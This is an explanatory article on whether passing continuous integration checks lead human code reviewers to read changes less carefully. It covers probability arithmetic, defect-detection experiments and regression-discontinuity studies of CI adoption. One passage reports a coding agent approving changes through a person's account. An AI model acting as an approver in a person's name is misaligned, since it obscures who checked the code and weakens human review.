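# How passing continuous integration checks change the scrutiny of human code reviewers

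## What does a passing check tell a reviewer, and what is left to judge?

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. Most software projects also run automated tests on the change and show the reviewer the result, usually as a green or red mark. The tests and the reviewer check some of the same things, so a reviewer who sees green has a reason to skip whatever the tests covered, and may skip other things too. A fair amount of research bears on whether people read less carefully once the tests have passed. To understand the findings, a reader needs to know what a green mark establishes and how researchers measure careful reading.

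### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery and decides to waive the fee on orders of 50 euros or more. A developer edits the function that computes the fee. That function is production code, the code that users run. The developer also writes test code to verify the production code. One test checks that the fee is zero on an order of 60 euros, and another checks that it is 5 euros on an order of 40 euros.

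The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can discuss and approve before it goes into the project. It contains the changed lines and a short description of their purpose. On GitHub, the most widely used host for such work, project settings determine whether approval is required. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* that some projects require it before merging and others let authors merge their own changes. The human steps vary little from tool to tool. Davila and Nunes (2021) describe them in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, which draws on 139 papers. The author prepares the change and picks reviewers, who read the code and discuss it. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or send it back for rework, which starts another round.

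Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change and reports the result. *Unveiling the Relationship Between Continuous Integration and Code Review* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a server builds the program, runs whatever tests the team has configured, and scans the code for errors without executing it. Each of these jobs is a check. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a check moves from queued to in progress to completed and then receives a conclusion such as success, failure or timed out. If a team makes a check compulsory, nobody can merge the change until that check passes. The reviewer sees the outcome as a small mark by the merge button and can open the logs in a click or two.

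Review tools generally record test results separately from human reviews. In Gerrit, a review tool common in large open-source and industrial projects, people vote from −2 to +2 under "Code Review", while tests vote under a label such as "Verified". *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes reviewers and verifiers as two roles, and a team can require a positive score from each before a change is merged. In OpenStack, a large family of cloud-computing projects, authors revise a change until the latest version passes both the CI checks and human review (*Cross-Project Flakiness*, 2026). Formally, then, a passing check never replaces a person's approval, but it may still affect how that person reaches it.

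A reviewer may know that the tests passed before reading any of the changed code. For *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), one of the researchers sat beside ten developers at a multinational company during 34 real reviews and asked them to think aloud. The developers considered CI status in the opening minutes, while they were choosing what to review and weighing the size and urgency of each change. They then considered who wrote the change and why, and only after that did they read the code.

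In the shop's case, both tests pass and the mark turns green. A colleague reads the change, perhaps comments on a variable name, and approves it. Then somebody merges it.

### What the tests establish

Suppose the developer wrote "more than 50" when the shop's rule was "50 or more". Both tests still pass, because 60 is above 50 and 40 is below it. But the shop wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros.

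The check worked correctly. A green mark means that for every input the tests tried, the program produced the output specified in the tests. If the shop has a few hundred older tests, it also means that the change has not broken any behaviour that somebody once thought worth testing, which a reviewer could hardly establish by reading. Let *P*(*x*) be the fee the program charges on an order *x*, and *S*(*x*) the fee the shop intends. A passing suite shows that *P*(*x*) = *y* for each pair (*x*, *y*) in the tests, but the shop wants *P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every order. The suite can pass while *P*(*x*) differs from *S*(*x*) if no test covers *x*, as with the order of exactly 50 euros, or if a test has the wrong *y*.

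A wrong *y* is worse. If the developer had misread the rule, a third test might require a 5-euro fee on a 50-euro order. That test would pass on the faulty function and fail when a later developer corrected it. Sun and colleagues warn that faulty or incomplete tests can mask defects, give false confidence and even entrench incorrect behaviour. The risk is greatest when one person writes both the function and its tests, since a single misunderstanding can end up in both. Their agreement is then evidence of how the developer read the rule, but little evidence that this reading is correct.

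Some faults don't change what the code outputs for a given input. The shop's code may already have a promotions module where a free-delivery rule belongs, and the new code may duplicate half of that module. No test will fail because of the duplication, but it will cause a bug when someone, perhaps a year later, changes the threshold in one place and forgets the other.

A check can also mislead when it hasn't done what people assume it did. GitHub displays a skipped job as a success, even if the job is required, and lets anyone with write access to a project set the state of a check. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that a merge script at a fintech startup had recorded failed checks as passing. An unreliable test, a misconfigured job or selective reporting can give a change a passing mark it doesn't deserve. The discussion below assumes that the checks ran as reported.

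### What the reviewer adds

A passing check still leaves a good deal for a person to judge. Google divides approval into three parts, according to its published account of its engineering practice. Another engineer confirms that the code is appropriate, does what its author claims and is easy to understand. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there. Someone qualified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the company's conventions. One person often covers all three. Google says automated tests and analysis have reduced the need for people to check correctness, though they may never remove it. It also doesn't consider correctness the main benefit of review, and gives more weight to whether other engineers will understand the code, because people read code many more times than they write it.

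For the delivery fee, a reviewer might ask whether "50 euros or more" means before or after a discount voucher. That depends on what the shop intended, which the reviewer can learn from an issue tracker or a colleague. The reviewer might also ask whether the rule belongs in the promotions module, whether the next developer will quickly see where the threshold is set, and whether a customer could tamper with the order total before it reaches the function. Automated scanners catch some security flaws, but they can't determine which figures this shop should trust.

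The reviewer also has to judge the tests themselves. A reviewer who asks "where is the test for exactly 50?" has found the defect without running anything. Sun and colleagues describe reviewing test code as a distinct skill, because the reviewer has to work out what each test is for, whether it is adequate and what it leaves uncovered. This part of the review bears most directly on the value of a passing check, which can be no more reliable than the tests behind it.

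Developers' stated reasons for reviewing code only partly fit this picture. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, of whom 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason and 39% ranked code improvement first, which includes readability and consistency. In the survey of research software engineers in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), the two most common reasons for valuing review were better code and shared knowledge, and some respondents also mentioned maintainability and design.

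Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 29% concerned code improvement and 14% concerned defects. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six raised high-level problems and five raised security. The surveyed programmers also rated finding defects as requiring the fullest understanding of a change, which probably explains much of the gap. So in many cases, the review that a passing check might displace was not deep to begin with, and any estimate of what is lost has to start from how people actually review code.

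### How researchers measure scrutiny

Scrutiny here means the care with which a reviewer examines a change. Because nobody can observe it directly, researchers infer it, mainly from four traces, each of which can mislead.

The number of comments is the easiest trace of a review to collect, but it depends heavily on who wrote the code. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, examined logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google and found that developers in their first year there typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as others. Reviewers may have more to ask and teach these developers without reading their code more carefully. Comments also vary in value. One senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed a security problem. Comment counts are also hard to interpret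 in research on CI, because if a style checker now catches formatting mistakes, reviewers will leave fewer comments even when they read as closely as before.

Review time is an imperfect measure of scrutiny because most of the time between opening and approval is likely to be waiting. Google's median for the whole process was under four hours, whereas the reviews that Heander and colleagues watched, at a different company, took 19 minutes on average and ranged from 1 minute to 75. Sadowski and colleagues came closer to measuring reading time by logging what developers did in the review tool and in other tools. They grouped actions on the same change into one session as long as no gap exceeded ten minutes, and found that developers spent a mean of 3.2 hours per week reviewing. Few projects keep logs of that kind, and even with them, a researcher can't tell whether a developer spent the ten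 minutes between two clicks thinking about the change or taking a break.

The number of defects found is the measure closest to what many teams want from review, but it depends on how many defects were there. A reviewer who finds none may have been careless or may have read a clean change, and changes that have passed their tests should be cleaner than average. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting known defects, while studies of real projects often count defects that surface after release. McIntosh and colleagues counted defects fixed in the six months after each release of three large open-source systems. After allowing for size, complexity and other known influences, they estimated that components with lax participation in review had up to five additional defects. This is good evidence that participation and quality go together, though the count misses defects that nobody reports.

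The fourth trace is approval without comment, which researchers commonly read as a rubber stamp. McIntosh and colleagues reason that if developers approve changes without discussing them, review probably adds little. Yet most changes at Google receive no comment beyond the approval, even though review there is compulsory and, by most accounts, taken seriously. In the think-aloud sessions, 13 of the 34 reviews ended in a positive vote with no comment, and those 13 lasted from 1 to 21 minutes. One that took nine minutes contained 34 coded passages of spoken reasoning, matching the average for all the reviews, while others were over in a minute. A repository would record all 13 alike. As Manji notes, an approval on GitHub consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time, with nothing about what any person read. At that startup the approver was sometimes a coding agent, an AI system that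 edits code, runs tests and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction, working through a person's account.

### Two different comparisons

Studies of CI and review look for two effects that are easy to confuse. The adoption effect is the difference between a project's reviews before and after it adopted automated checks. Sun and colleagues compared comments in six large projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, and found that reviewers discussed test code less afterwards. The result effect is the difference between reviews of changes whose checks passed and reviews of changes whose checks failed or were not shown. Rahman and Roy, whose work Silva and colleagues summarise, looked for a result effect by using thousands of build logs to relate a build's outcome to the amount of reviewing that followed.

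Either effect can exist without the other. If a project's reviewers averaged five comments per pull request before adoption and average three afterwards, whether the checks pass or fail, the adoption effect is a drop of two comments and the result effect is zero. Another project might average four comments before adoption. Afterwards, half its changes fail at first and get six comments each, while the other half pass and get two. The average is still four, so the adoption effect is zero, but passing changes get four fewer comments than failing ones.

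Silva and colleagues report that Cassee and colleagues found fewer discussion comments after projects adopted CI, while Rahman and Roy found that successful builds were associated with more reviewer participation. These findings point in different directions but don't contradict each other, because the first concerns adopting CI and the second concerns build results. The effect of build results bears more directly on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information.

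Each comparison has its own confounders. A project that adopts CI is also growing older, gaining and losing contributors, and perhaps changing its review rules in the same month. Contributors may also start fixing their mistakes before requesting review, which leaves reviewers less to say. Changes that pass differ from changes that fail in other ways too. They may be smaller or come from people who know the code better, and reviewers might have treated them differently even without seeing the check result. The cleanest test would show the same change to different reviewers, some with a green mark and some without.

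## How much less scrutiny does a passing check justify?

If an experiment of that kind found that people read a change less carefully when it carries a green mark, they might be right to do so. Passing tests are evidence that a change is sound, and a reviewer who ignored them would waste time that other changes need. Calling the drop in care a mistake requires a standard for how large a drop the evidence warrants. In research on cockpit automation, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets such a standard by defining how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task, given the drawbacks of looking, so that their actual behaviour can be compared with it. For code review, Bayes' rule and some counting give a rough equivalent.

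### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. Here, the chance that a passing change is defective equals the share of all changes that are defective and pass anyway, divided by the share of all changes that pass. In symbols, with *D* for a defect:

*P*(*D* | pass) = *P*(pass | *D*) × *P*(*D*) / *P*(pass)

*P*(pass | *D*) is the chance that the tests miss an existing defect. It can vary greatly by type of defect.

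An invented project has 1,000 changes. In 100, the author made a coding slip, such as a wrong comparison. In another 100, the author misread the requirement and wrote tidy code for the wrong rule. The remaining 800 are sound. The tests catch 90 of the slips but only 5 of the misreadings, because the author usually wrote the tests from the same misunderstanding. Of the 905 changes that pass, 10 contain a slip and 95 contain a misreading.

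After the checks pass, the chance of a slip falls from 10% to 10/905, or 1.1%. The chance of a misread requirement rises slightly to 95/905, or 10.5%, because most of the changes the tests removed had other defects. The overall chance of a defect falls from 20% to 11.6%. A reviewer would be right to think that a passing change is probably fine, but about four in five changes were fine before any test ran.

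In this example, a failure is far more informative than a pass, because every change that fails is defective. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a real case of the same asymmetry. A test generated for a bug in Django, a web framework, failed on the original code and passed on a coding agent's patch, but the patch failed the official tests. The generated test covered only part of the required behaviour.

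Real test failures are weaker evidence of a defect than those in the invented example, because tests can be wrong too. Industrial studies collected in *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) traced 27% to 53% of test failures in a group of automotive systems to errors in the tests or their specifications. But false alarms have little effect on how likely a passing change is to be defective. If 40 of the 800 sound changes failed by mistake, the share of defective changes among those that passed would rise only from 11.6% to 12.1%.

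### Reducing attention and moving it

The table adds a reviewer who finds 60% of the defects present, whatever their type, and counts the defects that still get through. It assumes that authors correctly fix everything the tests catch. In the last two rows, the reviewer leaves slips entirely to the tests.

| Tests and review | Slips | Misread requirements | Total escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, reviewer finds 60% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
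| Tests, reviewer finds 60% | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Tests, reviewer finds 30% | 7 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Tests, reviewer finds 60% of misreadings and no slips | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Tests, reviewer finds 70% of misreadings and no slips | 10 | 28.5 | 38.5 |

If the reviewer stays as careful as before, the tests cut escaped defects from 80 to 42. If the reviewer is half as careful with every kind of defect, the total rises to 73.5, which erases most of the gain. Of those, 66.5 are misread requirements, compared with 40 when there were no tests. If the reviewer's detection rate falls below about 24%, more defects escape than with a careful reviewer and no tests.

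A reviewer who stops looking for slips but checks requirements as carefully as before lets 48 defects through. That is only six more than in a full review, and the reviewer saves the time spent looking for slips. If using some of that time to read the issue or ask the shop what it meant raises the detection rate for misreadings to 70%, fewer defects escape than in a full review. A pass can therefore justify shifting a lot of attention to what the tests don't cover, but it gives hardly any reason to review the whole change less carefully.

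Reviewers may leave fewer comments because they have moved on to checking requirements or because they have stopped reading closely. The table is evidence about the adoption effect, and the percentages before it are evidence about the result effect.

Reviewers may find it harder to shift their attention than the table suggests. Checking a comparison line by line helps a reviewer understand what the code does, and one who skips that step may never notice that the rule itself is wrong. Finding out how far people can drop one search without weakening the other would take evidence from actual reviews as well as arithmetic.

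### When a lighter review is right

Reviewers' time costs money, so it can also make sense to reduce total effort. Suppose one more minute spent looking for a slip raises the chance of finding it, if there is one, by 2 percentage points, and a slip that reaches customers costs the company 1,000 euros. Before the tests run, that minute is worth 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 2 euros. After a pass, it is worth about 22 cents. If a developer's minute costs 1 euro, the reviewer should then stop looking for slips, but a minute spent on the requirement, if equally productive, is still worth 2.10 euros.

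In a payment system where a missed mistake costs 10,000 euros, the same minute of review is worth about 2.20 euros even after a pass, so the reviewer should carry on. Where a mistake costs next to nothing and anyone can undo it, a very brief look or automatic approval may be the better choice. A pass also doesn't reduce the benefits of review for readability and shared knowledge.

All of this depends on strong tests, and a 90% catch rate is generous. *Back to the Future!* (2023) examined 809 real bugs in Defects4J, a widely used collection of faults from Java projects, and found that tests written without knowledge of the bug had exposed 150 of them, or 19%. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that developers had written before or independently of the fault caught 5 of 29 known Python bugs. Such collections probably make tests look weaker than they are, since a bug that a test catches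 at once is usually fixed before anyone records it.

Injecting artificial faults avoids that selection. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) did this in three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The existing tests caught at least 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults, depending on the project, and at most 34% to 57%. The experiment was deliberately harsh, so these figures aren't typical catch rates either. Still, they suggest that a team should demonstrate the 90% figure before relying on it.

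If the tests in the invented project caught 30 slips instead of 90, 7.3% of passing changes would still contain one. A reviewer who kept finding 60% of defects would miss 66, but one who halved their care and found only 30% would miss 115.5, more than the 80 missed when there were no tests.

The strength of a passing check also varies within a project. *Testability First!* (2019) analysed 200 randomly chosen bugs in one software project and found that they affected 244 components, only eight of which had unit tests, which test small pieces of code in isolation. That low number may only mean that most of the project's components were untested, but the tested ones did have fewer bugs. The study also classified 140 of the cases as hard to test, and developers had almost never written tests for such code. A reviewer could have learned very little from a passing check on a change to that code.

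A reviewer also cannot infer strong tests from other signs of diligence. Khatami and Zaidman (2024), in *State-of-the-practice in quality assurance in Java-based open source software development*, studied 1,454 popular projects and found only weak correlations among some of the practices they measured, which included testing, code review and CI. A team that wants to know how much review it can skip needs its own figures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording how many wrong patches a check catches, how many correct ones it lets through, how many cases stay unresolved and what resources the checking uses. The team cannot judge how much evidence a pass provides without the first of these numbers.

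### Do tests and reviewers miss the same defects?

In the table, the reviewer was equally good at finding both sorts of defect. If the reviewer instead finds 80% of slips and 40% of misreadings, 80 defects still escape without tests. With tests, 59 escape instead of 42, because the tests have already caught most of the slips, which this reviewer is best at finding. If the two rates are swapped, only 25 escape with tests. Two reviewers with the same average skill can therefore catch very different numbers of the defects that tests miss. Small logic errors dominated the defect comments in Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft sample, which suggests that many real reviewers are better at finding slips, though comments don't show which defects reviewers missed.

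Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general rule. Let *a*(*i*) be the chance that a reviewer misses fault *i*, and *b*(*i*) the chance that testing misses it. Averaged over all faults, the chance that both miss is:

mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one method to find also tend to be hard for the other, and the pair then misses more faults than the two separate miss rates would suggest. It is negative when faults that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other.

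Data from an experiment on railway signalling software give an estimate of how many faults code reading and testing miss, separately and together. Computer science students were trained either to check code by reading it or to test it, and eight faults were planted in each of two programs. The analysis used 27 checkers and 36 testers. On average, checkers missed 42.6% of the faults and testers missed 48.3%. If the faults missed by checkers were unrelated to those missed by testers, one check plus one test would leave 20.6% undetected. The estimate from the data was 18.9%, compared with 24.4% for two checks and 30.6% for two tests.

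The two methods' miss rates varied sharply between faults. One fault escaped 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers, while checkers missed 70% of the faults in the labels that describe a train's route over the track and testers missed 29%. Combining the methods did better than it would have if their misses were unrelated, but that advantage came entirely from one program. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive. With 16 faults, the exact figures deserve little weight. The experiment also included only faults that both methods could detect. This leaves out defects that no test would reveal, so the results probably understate how much reading adds.

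Other experiments have broadly found that the methods differ in what they detect, but their results conflict on which detects more. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), professional programmers detected the most faults by reading code. In *Detection or isolation of defects* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003), unit testing detected significantly more defects than inspection, but inspectors traced a larger share of the defects they detected to their source. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals examined one small program. Group reading was as effective as the computer-based methods, and individual results varied greatly. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues compared 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006) and called the results somewhat inconclusive,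 though they also thought the methods might complement each other.

For style checkers and other code scanners, the overlap with review looks larger. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*, Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2017) ran three such tools on five Java projects, mostly from a telecommunications company. The tools found mainly different defects from the tests. Only one project was also reviewed, and its reviewers found every type of defect that the tools found there. The tools were more thorough within those types, finding seven unused variables where the reviewers noted one, but the reviewers also found wrong results and faulty error handling that the tools missed. One informal review by three people is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a passing scan lets a reviewer stop checking for unused variables and not much else.

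In a more recent study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes that had already passed the tests, along with some human changes that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers didn't know who had written what. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, and even after adjusting for that strictness, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed. They objected to poor code quality, damage elsewhere in the program and sometimes a failure to solve the original problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt, so the proportion doesn't carry over to a colleague's work or to newer models. Still, the objections show that reviewers can find the kinds of faults that tests tend to miss in changes that have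 passed.

Littlewood and colleagues' 18.9% undetected share also depends on their checkers and testers having worked separately, so that no checker knew whether a test had passed. At the railway contractors whose work inspired the experiment, checking and testing were not independent. If knowing that a test had passed halved each checker's chance of finding a fault, the same data would put the undetected share at 33.6%, which is worse than testing twice and having nobody read the code.

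## Do reviewers discuss changes less after a project adopts automated checks?

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020), the study that addresses this question most directly, found that developers discussed pull requests less after their projects adopted Travis CI. It examined 685 GitHub projects that used the service, then the most popular CI service on the site. Its aim was to test the common expectation that reviewers can concentrate on aspects of quality that CI can't assess once CI does part of the checking. The drop in discussion neither confirms nor refutes this, because reviewers may have stopped making trivial comments or may be reading less of the code.

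Cassee and colleagues also looked at how often authors updated a pull request after opening it. If reviewers were commenting less because they were asking for fewer changes, authors should have made fewer updates too, but updates didn't fall in a way that could explain the drop in discussion. The researchers concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication, and called CI a "silent helper".

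Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik collected projects with more than 1,000 general comments on pull requests and at least one Travis build, according to *code_reviews*, the study's public code. They also checked whether Travis was the first CI service a project had used. So these were busy projects with plenty of discussion that could decline, and the study comes close to comparing no automated checks with some.

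The result is the average effect of adopting automated checks, across both changes that passed and changes that failed. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) instead reports a link between passing builds and new review participation.

### Finding a change at the adoption date

Projects change for many reasons as they grow, and some would have had quieter reviews a year later with or without CI. To allow for this, Cassee and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, a statistical method that looks for a jump or a change of trend at a cutoff, here the date a project adopted Travis. Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Continuous Integration on Other Software Development Practices*, had introduced the method to research on software projects three years earlier. They took the first appearance of a Travis configuration file as the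 adoption date, divided the time on either side into twelve periods of 30 days, and left out the month around the date itself. They then fitted an equation of this form:

*y* = α + β × time + γ × adopted + δ × time since adoption + error

In the analysis of discussion, *y* is the number of comments on a typical pull request in a given month. The slope before adoption is β. At adoption, *y* shifts by γ, and from then on the slope is β + δ. If adoption makes no difference, γ and δ are both zero and the earlier trend continues. The model also includes terms for each project's size and age, and a separate starting level for each project and programming language.

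Suppose reviewers on a project start out making 4 comments per pull request, and the number falls by 0.05 a month (β = −0.05), reaching 3.4 after a year. The project then adopts CI. The number drops immediately to 3.1 (γ = −0.3) and then falls by 0.08 a month, which is 0.03 faster than before (δ = −0.03). The average is 3.7 in the first year and 2.6 in the second, a drop of 1.1 comments. But if the old trend had continued, the second year's average would have been 3.1. About 0.6 of the drop would therefore have happened without CI, and adoption accounts for the other 0.5.

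Zhao and colleagues' results show how much this correction can matter. The time pull requests took to close was rising by about 3% a month before projects adopted Travis, and it kept rising afterwards with no detectable change at the adoption date. Someone who compared only the two yearly averages would have concluded that CI slows projects down.

The method works best when people land on one side of the cutoff almost by chance, like students who score just above or just below a pass mark. But projects choose when to adopt CI, and they often change other things at the same time. Zhao and colleagues found that some projects adopted Travis during a larger overhaul in which developers also replaced their build system, moved folders and restructured their tests. Leaving out the month around adoption removes the temporary disruption, but if a project made some other lasting change that month,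 the estimated effect of CI will still include the effect of that change. The researchers also surveyed developers who had introduced Travis. Many of the 55 who replied said their projects had begun automated testing at about the same time, and one described a shift to working through pull requests.

The equation also assumes straight-line trends. If discussion falls steeply in a project's early years and then levels off by itself, two straight lines may fit the curve better than one, and the bend between them can look like an effect of adoption. A placebo test, in which researchers rerun the model with false adoption dates, gives some protection. If the same change appears at those dates too, adoption probably didn't cause it.

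### How large are the changes?

Two later studies applied nearly the same model to other kinds of automation, and their coefficients indicate the rough size of the changes. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,194 projects that had adopted a code review bot. Almost all of them used Coveralls or Codecov, which comment on each pull request to report code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. At adoption, the number of pull requests merged per month rose by about 10% and the number rejected fell by about 15%. The study also reports that developers communicated less.

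Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Actions*, modelled 662 projects that had adopted Actions, drawn from the 5,000 most-starred on GitHub. They report that after adoption, discussion increased on merged pull requests and decreased on rejected ones. Their placebo tests supported the model.

Both studies modelled the logarithm of the median number of comments per month, so a coefficient of 0.023 means a difference of roughly 2.3%. The last column of the table combines the jump with twelve months of the changed trend to show the difference from a continuation of the earlier trend.

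| What projects adopted | Pull requests | Jump at adoption | Change in monthly trend | Difference after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review bot | Merged | +0.023 | −0.002 | About 0% |
| Code review bot | Rejected | −0.025 | 0.000 | −2% |
| GitHub Actions | Merged | −0.023 | +0.006 | +5% |
| GitHub Actions | Rejected | +0.034 | −0.018 | −17% |

For merged pull requests in the bot study, the finding that communication decreased is based on the trend in comments. Comments first rose by about 2%, perhaps because contributors had questions about the new reports, and then declined slightly faster than before. After a year, they were at about the level expected from the earlier trend. Wessel and colleagues are right that discussion was declining, but their estimates don't show that adopting a bot noticeably reduced discussion of merged changes.

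After projects adopted Actions, comments on merged pull requests dipped by about 2%, then passed the old trend after about four months and were 5% above it after a year. If a typical merged pull request on a project drew three comments, the dip would be less than a tenth of a comment and the later gain about a fifth at most, and nobody working on the project would notice either. The estimates are statistically significant mainly because the study had up to 24 monthly figures from each of several hundred projects, enough data to detect very small differences.

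Other factors influence discussion far more than adoption does. In the bot study's model of merged pull requests, the time a pull request stayed open explains about 2,500 times as much of the variation in comments as the two adoption terms together. The number of pull requests the project received that month explains the second-largest share.

The only sizeable drop in discussion was for rejected pull requests after projects adopted GitHub Actions, where a request that used to draw three comments would draw about half a comment fewer. Passing checks probably have little to do with this drop. A maintainer who sees a failed check can close the request for that reason, with little need to argue. Developers interviewed for the bot study described doing this, and one said that a maintainer can now simply point to the failed check. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development*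 (2021), a systematic review, also lists several studies in which CI helped teams identify and reject problematic submissions more quickly. A passing check is more likely to replace scrutiny in requests that developers go on to merge, and in the Actions study those requests drew slightly more discussion after adoption.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies compare different things. Codecov posts its report after the tests have passed, so a project that adds it normally has automated tests already. The bot study therefore measures the effect of adding a coverage report to existing checks. Many projects that adopted Actions were probably replacing an older CI service, and Wessel and colleagues describe Actions as displacing other services. If reviewers had already relaxed when their project adopted Travis, they would have had no reason to relax again when it switched to Actions.

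Actions can also do much more than run tests, such as welcome newcomers, publish packages or deploy a website. When Wessel and colleagues looked only at projects using Actions from the CI category, they found no significant change in comments on merged requests. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the estimated monthly increase was 0.009, larger than the 0.006 for all projects, and it was not significant only because the sample was smaller. Comments on rejected requests fell by 0.027 a month, a steeper decline than in the full sample.

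The researchers also counted comments differently. According to the bot study, Cassee and colleagues analysed both general comments on a pull request and comments on particular lines. The bot study left out comments by bots. The definition in the Actions study mentions no such exclusion, and Wessel and colleagues warn that automated comments can appear under a person's account. If some did, part of the rise in discussion may have come from automated comments.

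Both Wessel studies also control for how long requests stayed open and how many commits (recorded sets of changes) they contained. When projects adopted a bot, merged requests took about 29% longer to merge and contained about 15% more commits. Requests that stay open longer and contain more commits tend to attract more comments. The model therefore estimates discussion for requests with the same duration and number of commits, and leaves out any change in discussion that the bot caused by altering those two things.

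Individual projects can also differ from the average. Before the main bot study, the researchers examined two projects that had adopted Codecov, the Julia programming language and the web framework CakePHP. Comments increased substantially on CakePHP, for both merged and rejected pull requests, but did not change significantly on Julia. The researchers therefore predicted that bots would increase discussion, but the larger sample did not support this prediction.

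The Travis study is the strongest evidence on the adoption of CI itself. The other two studies don't contradict it, since most of their projects probably had some automated checks beforehand, but they don't replicate it either. They do give reason for caution about the size of any effect, because a statistically significant change in discussion can be too small to affect anyone's work.

### Machines can make the routine remarks

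Reviewers may comment less because a machine now reports problems they used to point out, so even a large fall in comments would not show whether they had become less careful. Wessel and colleagues interviewed 12 open-source developers about their findings, and one recalled a maintainer who constantly had to tell people that tests were missing. After the project adopted a coverage bot, she no longer had to do this, but she may have read the code as closely as before.

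Eight of the 12 developers thought the bots had changed what people discuss, and eight said they had seen less communication on their own projects. The interviewers had presented the statistical findings first and asked for possible reasons, so the developers may have been inclined to agree and offer a sensible explanation. One developer suggested that people might have become "a bit overdependent on bots", and another said that maintainers who trust a bot's report ask fewer questions. Two thought that developers may see repetitive bot comments as noise, and one of them added that people then pay less attention. That inattention would come from irritation with the tool rather than trust in it.

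Remarks from a larger group of developers modestly support the idea that CI frees reviewers for harder questions. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time of Merged Pull Requests* (2023) sorted 578 remarks about CI and code review. In 335 of them (58%), developers said that CI influences review, and in 87 they said that it doesn't. Automation was the most common theme, with 139 mentions. Only 25 remarks mentioned better focus, for instance on logic, security or design. More developers might have mentioned better focus if CI regularly led to it, but the low count doesn't show that it's rare, because they weren't necessarily asked to list every benefit.

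### Authors can fix faults before anyone comments

With CI, an author whose code crashes sees a failed check within minutes and can fix the fault before the reviewer looks at the code. The reviewer then has one fewer comment to make, no matter how carefully they review. Five of the developers in the bot study said that automated feedback prompts contributors to act, and one of them explained that it includes clear instructions on what to fix.

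Updates didn't fall along with discussion, but this doesn't show that reviewers contribute as much as before, because some updates may now respond to failed checks instead. Suppose authors used to update a request three times, each time because a reviewer had asked for something. After adoption, they still update it three times, but two of the updates fix failed checks and only one responds to a reviewer. If the checks caught the same two faults that reviewers used to catch, the project has lost nothing. If they caught two formatting errors that reviewers used to ignore, and reviewers stopped raising two real problems, the project is worse off even though the number of updates is the same.

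### Projects mature and change how they work

Some of the change may have nothing to do with automation. As a project ages, its regular contributors get to know the code and one another, so they need less explanation. Newcomers get more comments, as seen in Google's logs, so a project that attracts fewer of them could have less review discussion even if its reviewers treat each person's code as they always did.

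Baltes, Knack and colleagues (2018), in *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects*, show how easily researchers can mistake such a change for an effect of CI. They compared the year before and the year after 93 projects began using Travis. The median merge ratio, the share of commits that bring separate lines of work together, rose from 0.14 to 0.19. In 60 projects that showed no sign of using CI, the median also rose, from 0.12 in the first half of each project's history to 0.19 in the second. Earlier research had linked the increase to CI, but Baltes and colleagues think it more likely that projects merge more as they grow, or that developers everywhere were moving to pull requests.

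The comparison is imperfect because a midpoint is an arbitrary date and 60 projects is a small group, but Zhao and colleagues' estimates for merging support the same conclusion. In their model, the number of merges was already rising by about 2% a month before adoption, didn't jump when projects adopted Travis, and rose more slowly afterwards. There were more merges after adoption than before, but these figures give no reason to think that CI sped up merging.

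Average discussion per pull request could fall after a project adopts automated checks even if reviewers discuss each change as much as before. A result from Baltes and colleagues, who didn't measure discussion, suggests one way this could happen. In the projects that adopted Travis, the share of merges that came from pull requests rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Suppose a project handles 20 substantial changes a month through pull requests, with five comments on each. It then starts requiring pull requests for ten small fixes a month that developers used to add directly, and each fix draws one comment. The average falls from 5 comments to 3.7, even though reviewers discuss the substantial changes as much as before and now also look at small fixes that nobody used to review.

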